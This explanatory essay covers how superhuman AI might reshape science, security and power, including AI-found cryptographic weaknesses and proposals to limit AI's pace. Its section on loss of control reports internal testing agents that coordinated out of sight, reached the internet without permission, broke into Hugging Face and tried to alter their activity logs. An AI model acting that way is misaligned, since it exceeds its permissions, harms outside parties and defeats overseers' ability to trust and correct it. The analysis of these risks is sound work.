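A solver could bring a cure two years sooner by making two rounds of year-long experiments unnecessary, but only if it is good at choosing experiments. How much the world would change therefore depends on two open questions. One is whether superhuman ability stays limited to problems whose answers can be checked or becomes general. The other is whether experiments, construction and consent continue to limit the pace of change (tight bottlenecks) or better designs and more money can speed them up (loose bottlenecks).

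How much the solver's generality matters depends on how tight the bottlenecks in building and testing are. Suppose a project needs 4 years of thinking and 6 years of building and testing, and half of the thinking consists of checkable problems. A narrow solver does that half instantly, which cuts the project from 10 years to 8. A general solver does all of the thinking instantly, which cuts it to 6. If the bottlenecks are loose and building and testing shrink to 1 year, the project takes 3 years with a narrow solver and 1 year with a general one.

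| | Tight bottlenecks | Loose bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow ability** | 8 years | 3 years |
| **General ability** | 6 years | 1 year |

These numbers are invented, but they show why people who disagree about bottlenecks also disagree about how much generality matters. A general solver finishes the project only a third faster than a narrow one if bottlenecks are tight, but three times as fast if they are loose.

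### If the ability stays narrow

If bottlenecks are tight, mathematics and programming would change first. Chemists would get better software but would still choose their own experiments and wait for the results. Software would become very cheap, but total economic output would hardly change, because nurses, builders and managers would work much as before. Security would change sooner than the economy, since an attacker needs only one flaw in a program or a cipher, and a computer can check whether the attack works. Power would shift towards whoever learned of such flaws first. But a company with a superhuman AI mathematician would plan and negotiate no better than its rivals.

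In this case, AI would keep resolving famous conjectures while output per person and the number of new medicines stayed on their old trends. Confirming this would take years, because a drug that AI designed today would probably not reach patients before the 2030s.

If bottlenecks are loose, companies have a strong reason to turn open-ended problems into checkable ones. For example, a laboratory where robots make and measure a new battery material overnight gives a narrow solver the test it needs. The ability would then spread from field to field as people built such tests. Batteries and industrial enzymes would improve long before psychiatry or education, where people disagree about what to measure. Growth would be strong but uneven, and the owners of laboratories and private data would gain power along with the AI companies. Armies would get better drones and radar sooner than better strategy,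 because engineers can try out drones and radar on a test range. We could recognise this case if progress in some fields jumped soon after somebody built a cheap test, while similar fields without one stayed slow.

### If the ability becomes general

A general solver would choose better drug targets and design trials that fail less often, even if each trial took as long as before. Laboratories would soon have more good proposals than they could test. Analysts, lawyers and managers would lose bargaining power, while scarce things such as laboratory space, electricity and land with planning permission would become more valuable.

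This case could be dangerous even if the economy grew slowly, because a government or company could use the AI to gain a large advantage in work that requires hardly any construction, such as planning a military campaign or persuading an official. We would have evidence of being in this case if experts comparing research plans without knowing who wrote them preferred the AI's, and those plans later succeeded more often, but the time from a drug's design to its approval barely fell.

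Good had in mind a general solver with loose bottlenecks. In that case, medicine and engineering might advance by decades within a few years, and whoever controlled the best systems could out-produce everyone else as well as out-plan them. The world economy has been growing by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. At 30% a year, it would double in less than three. The evidence for this case would have to be physical, such as a steep fall in the time needed to build a power station or a chip factory, since test scores could not establish it.

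Different cases could hold in different fields at the same time. Even within one field, bottlenecks may slow attackers less than defenders, as the recent news about cryptography shows.

### Weaknesses in the mathematics of secrecy

The security of online payments and messages depends on mathematical problems that people believe are hard. In RSA, a widely used system from 1977, a website publishes two numbers, for example 33 and 3. To send the message 4, a customer's computer works out $4^3 = 64$, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The website uses a secret number, 7, to recover the message, because $31^7$ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33.

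Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can find the secret number. It is the number whose product with the published 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $(3-1)(11-1) = 20$. Real systems use numbers with more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a fast way to factor them on ordinary computers or proved that none exists.

Looking for one is a problem whose answers can be checked and which needs no further information, so it is the kind of problem on which AI has done best. In September, Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI might break the assumptions behind public-key encryption systems such as RSA.

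On 2 December, three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that "American SI companies have disclosed discoveries" affecting some cryptography in current use. ("SI" is their abbreviation for "Super Intelligence".) They saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA's own notice that day was more alarming, describing "a significant threat" to systems that keep sensitive information secret, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

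Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies named no algorithm, but they said the weaknesses don't affect the US agency NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. This suggests that older systems like RSA are affected, but the companies have not confirmed it.

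The two government assessments may differ because some secrets have to last much longer than others. Spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once an attack becomes practical, and the NSA believes they are already doing so, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a rule for this. If data must stay secret for $x$ years, replacing the system takes $y$ years, and a practical attack is $z$ years away, some data will leak when

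$$x + y > z$$

Suppose replacing the encryption takes 3 years and an attack on it is 10 years away. A password that its owner changes every year is safe, since 1 + 3 is less than 10, but an informant's name that must stay secret for 30 years is not safe, even though nobody can read it today.

AI can shorten $z$ quickly, because an attack is mathematics that anyone can copy in seconds. It does much less to shorten $y$. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch to post-quantum systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Other organisations have equipment that is harder to update, and the NSA warned that some devices on sale today may be impossible to secure later. A narrow ability can affect nearly everyone, because so many systems depend on one mathematical assumption.

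The replacements also rest on unproved assumptions. Many of them use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position seems to be very hard. On 30 November, Anthropic published separate AI discoveries about lattices with extra structure, which two of NIST's first three post-quantum standards use. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, explains that the new attack would need a quantum computer of astronomical size. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, likewise sees no immediate threat but thinks the result is too important to dismiss. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that organisations need to be able to swap algorithms quickly instead of trusting any one of them.

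Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptographic theory, wants researchers to disclose dangerous discoveries carefully but not to slow their research. Cryptographers trust a system because able people have tried to break it and failed, and no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser discloses a commercial interest as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products.

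This episode gives her some support, because the findings gave defenders a reason to hurry. But a pause could help if it delayed attackers by more than it delayed the repairs. Outsiders can't judge whether it would, because they don't know how hard the weaknesses were to find, and Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the dates of discovery. That secrecy is probably wise while people replace the old systems, but it also removes the independent scrutiny that Goldwasser values. For now, two companies and some officials know which systems are weak, while many people who depend on such systems don't. Bitcoin owners, for example, rely on a kind of mathematics called elliptic curves, and nobody has told them whether it is affected.

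### Benefits and dangers for society

Chan and colleagues consider what would happen if AI research accelerated sharply and produced systems superhuman in many fields. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They expect benefits such as medical cures, and perhaps atom-by-atom manufacturing, to arrive years or decades early. They also describe three dangers.

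Harms could arrive faster than people can adapt. In computer security, AI could speed up both attack and defence, though organisations may be slow to install the fixes. In biology, AI might help design both a virus and a vaccine, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. If infections double every five days, they grow about a thousandfold in fifty days, while a factory that makes the same number of doses every day has made only ten times as many after fifty days as after five.

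People could also lose control of AI systems. As AI does more of the research on its successors, people have fewer chances to notice problems and gradually lose the expertise to fix them. An AI system with its own aims might then pass them on to the next model. Chan and colleagues mention an incident in which OpenAI had about 1,200 internal agents do security tests in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. People could lose control even if AI's problem-solving ability isn't general, because much AI research is checkable and companies have a reason to automate it first.

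The third danger is to the checks on power between states, companies and branches of government. These work only while nobody can vastly out-think everyone else. A country with a small lead in AI might turn it into a decisive military advantage, and a rival that feared this might attack first. Within a country, leaders who had automated the work of the state would need fewer people to cooperate with them.

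Chan and colleagues admit that all of this is uncertain. AI might become superhuman in mathematics and computer security long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give people more time. Even general ability might not speed up technology much if experiments, supply chains and regulation limit progress. AI could also speed up safety research, and wide access to good models could stop anyone from getting too far ahead.

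Wide access would protect people least in an intelligence explosion, when they would most need protection, because the same lag would leave others further behind. By one cited estimate, openly available models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If progress became ten times as fast and that lag stayed the same, the leader would be ahead by 40 months of progress at today's rate.

### When answers outrun understanding

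OpenAI's release of 372 results on 6 October shows how answers can arrive before people understand them. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards this result for much of her career, but she found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what a central part of the construction achieved, it pieced the answer together from claims scattered throughout the paper.

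A machine-checked proof is enough for a mathematician who mainly wants to know whether a statement is true, but many want more. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a remark by the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding." As an example from his own research, David Bessis describes a theorem he considers his second best, although it was easy to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to express. Those definitions later helped him solve a well-known problem, and other people used them in a 700-page book. If he is right about where the difficulty lies, a machine that only proves statements it is given leaves much of the work undone. But he wrote in April, before most of the year's results, and he doesn't show that machines can't find good definitions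 too.

Lack of understanding is more dangerous when people act on an answer. Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, imagines an AI designing a one-terawatt fusion power station using principles no human had thought of, with robots ready to build it. Engineers would have no experience of similar plants. The AI might supply a proof that the design is safe, but a proof applies only to a mathematical model of the plant. Somebody would still have to ask whether the model matches the real materials, and what happens to the stored energy if the plant shuts down suddenly.

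Amit Sahai, a computer scientist, therefore wants a "deployable intellectual reserve", communities of mathematically trained people who can study important AI discoveries with the help of AI. He suggests that research groups might spend a term or a year on one set of ideas. Assigning a group of five to each of the 372 October results for a year would have required 1,860 people. Monthly releases of that size would require more than 22,000.

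An obvious reply is that machines could do the understanding as well, perhaps by explaining their discoveries to people, as Astra did for Moshkovitz. Sahai welcomes that kind of help but doubts that it would let fewer people keep up, since people need time to understand anything deeply. It is also hard to train AI to explain things well, because no program can reliably tell whether an explanation is clear. Researchers could test explanations indirectly, for instance by seeing whether readers can then solve a related problem or find a mistake planted in the proof.

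The reply could also mean that AI decides whether to build the power station. Sahai calls this a serious position and grants that human involvement does not always improve a technical decision. He objects on the basis of values, because people would be living with enormous decisions whose reasons no human community understood, and he thinks they should keep the ability to consider alternatives. Airline passengers already trust machines they don't understand, but they can rely on engineers who do. If AI became much more reliable than those engineers, insisting on human understanding would lead to more deaths or higher costs, and Sahai's argument does not determine how much of either to accept.

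*The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026) reports that the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences expects people to remain essential for choosing questions, judging whether results are reliable and putting them to use. A narrow problem solver would leave those tasks to people, but a more general one might take over some of them.

Meanwhile, fewer people may be able to understand the mathematics. Ranade (2026), in *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, describes a student who no longer felt like putting in any effort because models could do everything from a prompt. The mathematician Terence Tao also sees a threat to open research. Willison (2026) quotes him comparing good open problems to a non-renewable resource that people are mining. Even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first, which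 gives mathematicians a reason not to share promising ideas.

One remedy is to change what earns mathematicians credit. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, proposes rewarding new "motivated explanations" much as universities have rewarded new proofs. He argues in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that proofs were a stand-in for human understanding, and no longer work as one when a machine can produce them without it.

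### What people expect, and when

Chan and colleagues expect AI to do much more of AI research within a few years, and take seriously the possibility that it will do all of it. On METR's measure, the length of task that models can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continued, by mid-2028 models could complete tasks that take an expert several months. The extrapolation is tentative, and because METR's tasks are checked automatically, the trend is weak evidence about when AI will become good at open-ended work.

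Some students fear that nobody will need them, but the mathematician Po-Shen Loh argues in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* (2026) that no industry will have enough people for all the jobs that need doing. This is easier to believe if AI's ability stays narrow, because a general solver could do much of the extra work itself.

Even people who follow AI closely have had trouble keeping up with its progress. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls a dinner where someone asked how long AI would need to prove the hypothesis, and suggested several more years. Aaronson warned against being sure of that, and woke the next morning to news of the proof.

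### Limiting the pace

Because forecasts are unreliable, some people want rules that apply whenever the acceleration comes. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limits on how fast AI's capabilities may increase. They also want companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast their algorithms are improving, so that officials could tell when an intelligence explosion had begun. They warn that a government could abuse these powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one.

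Companies and countries that fear falling behind have a reason to break any agreement to slow down. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare ways to verify that everyone is complying.

Limiting AI capabilities also requires measuring them, and no single measure is enough if abilities can grow separately. A model might stay under a limit on general ability and still find a way to break the encryption that banks use, so tests of particular dangerous skills would be needed too.
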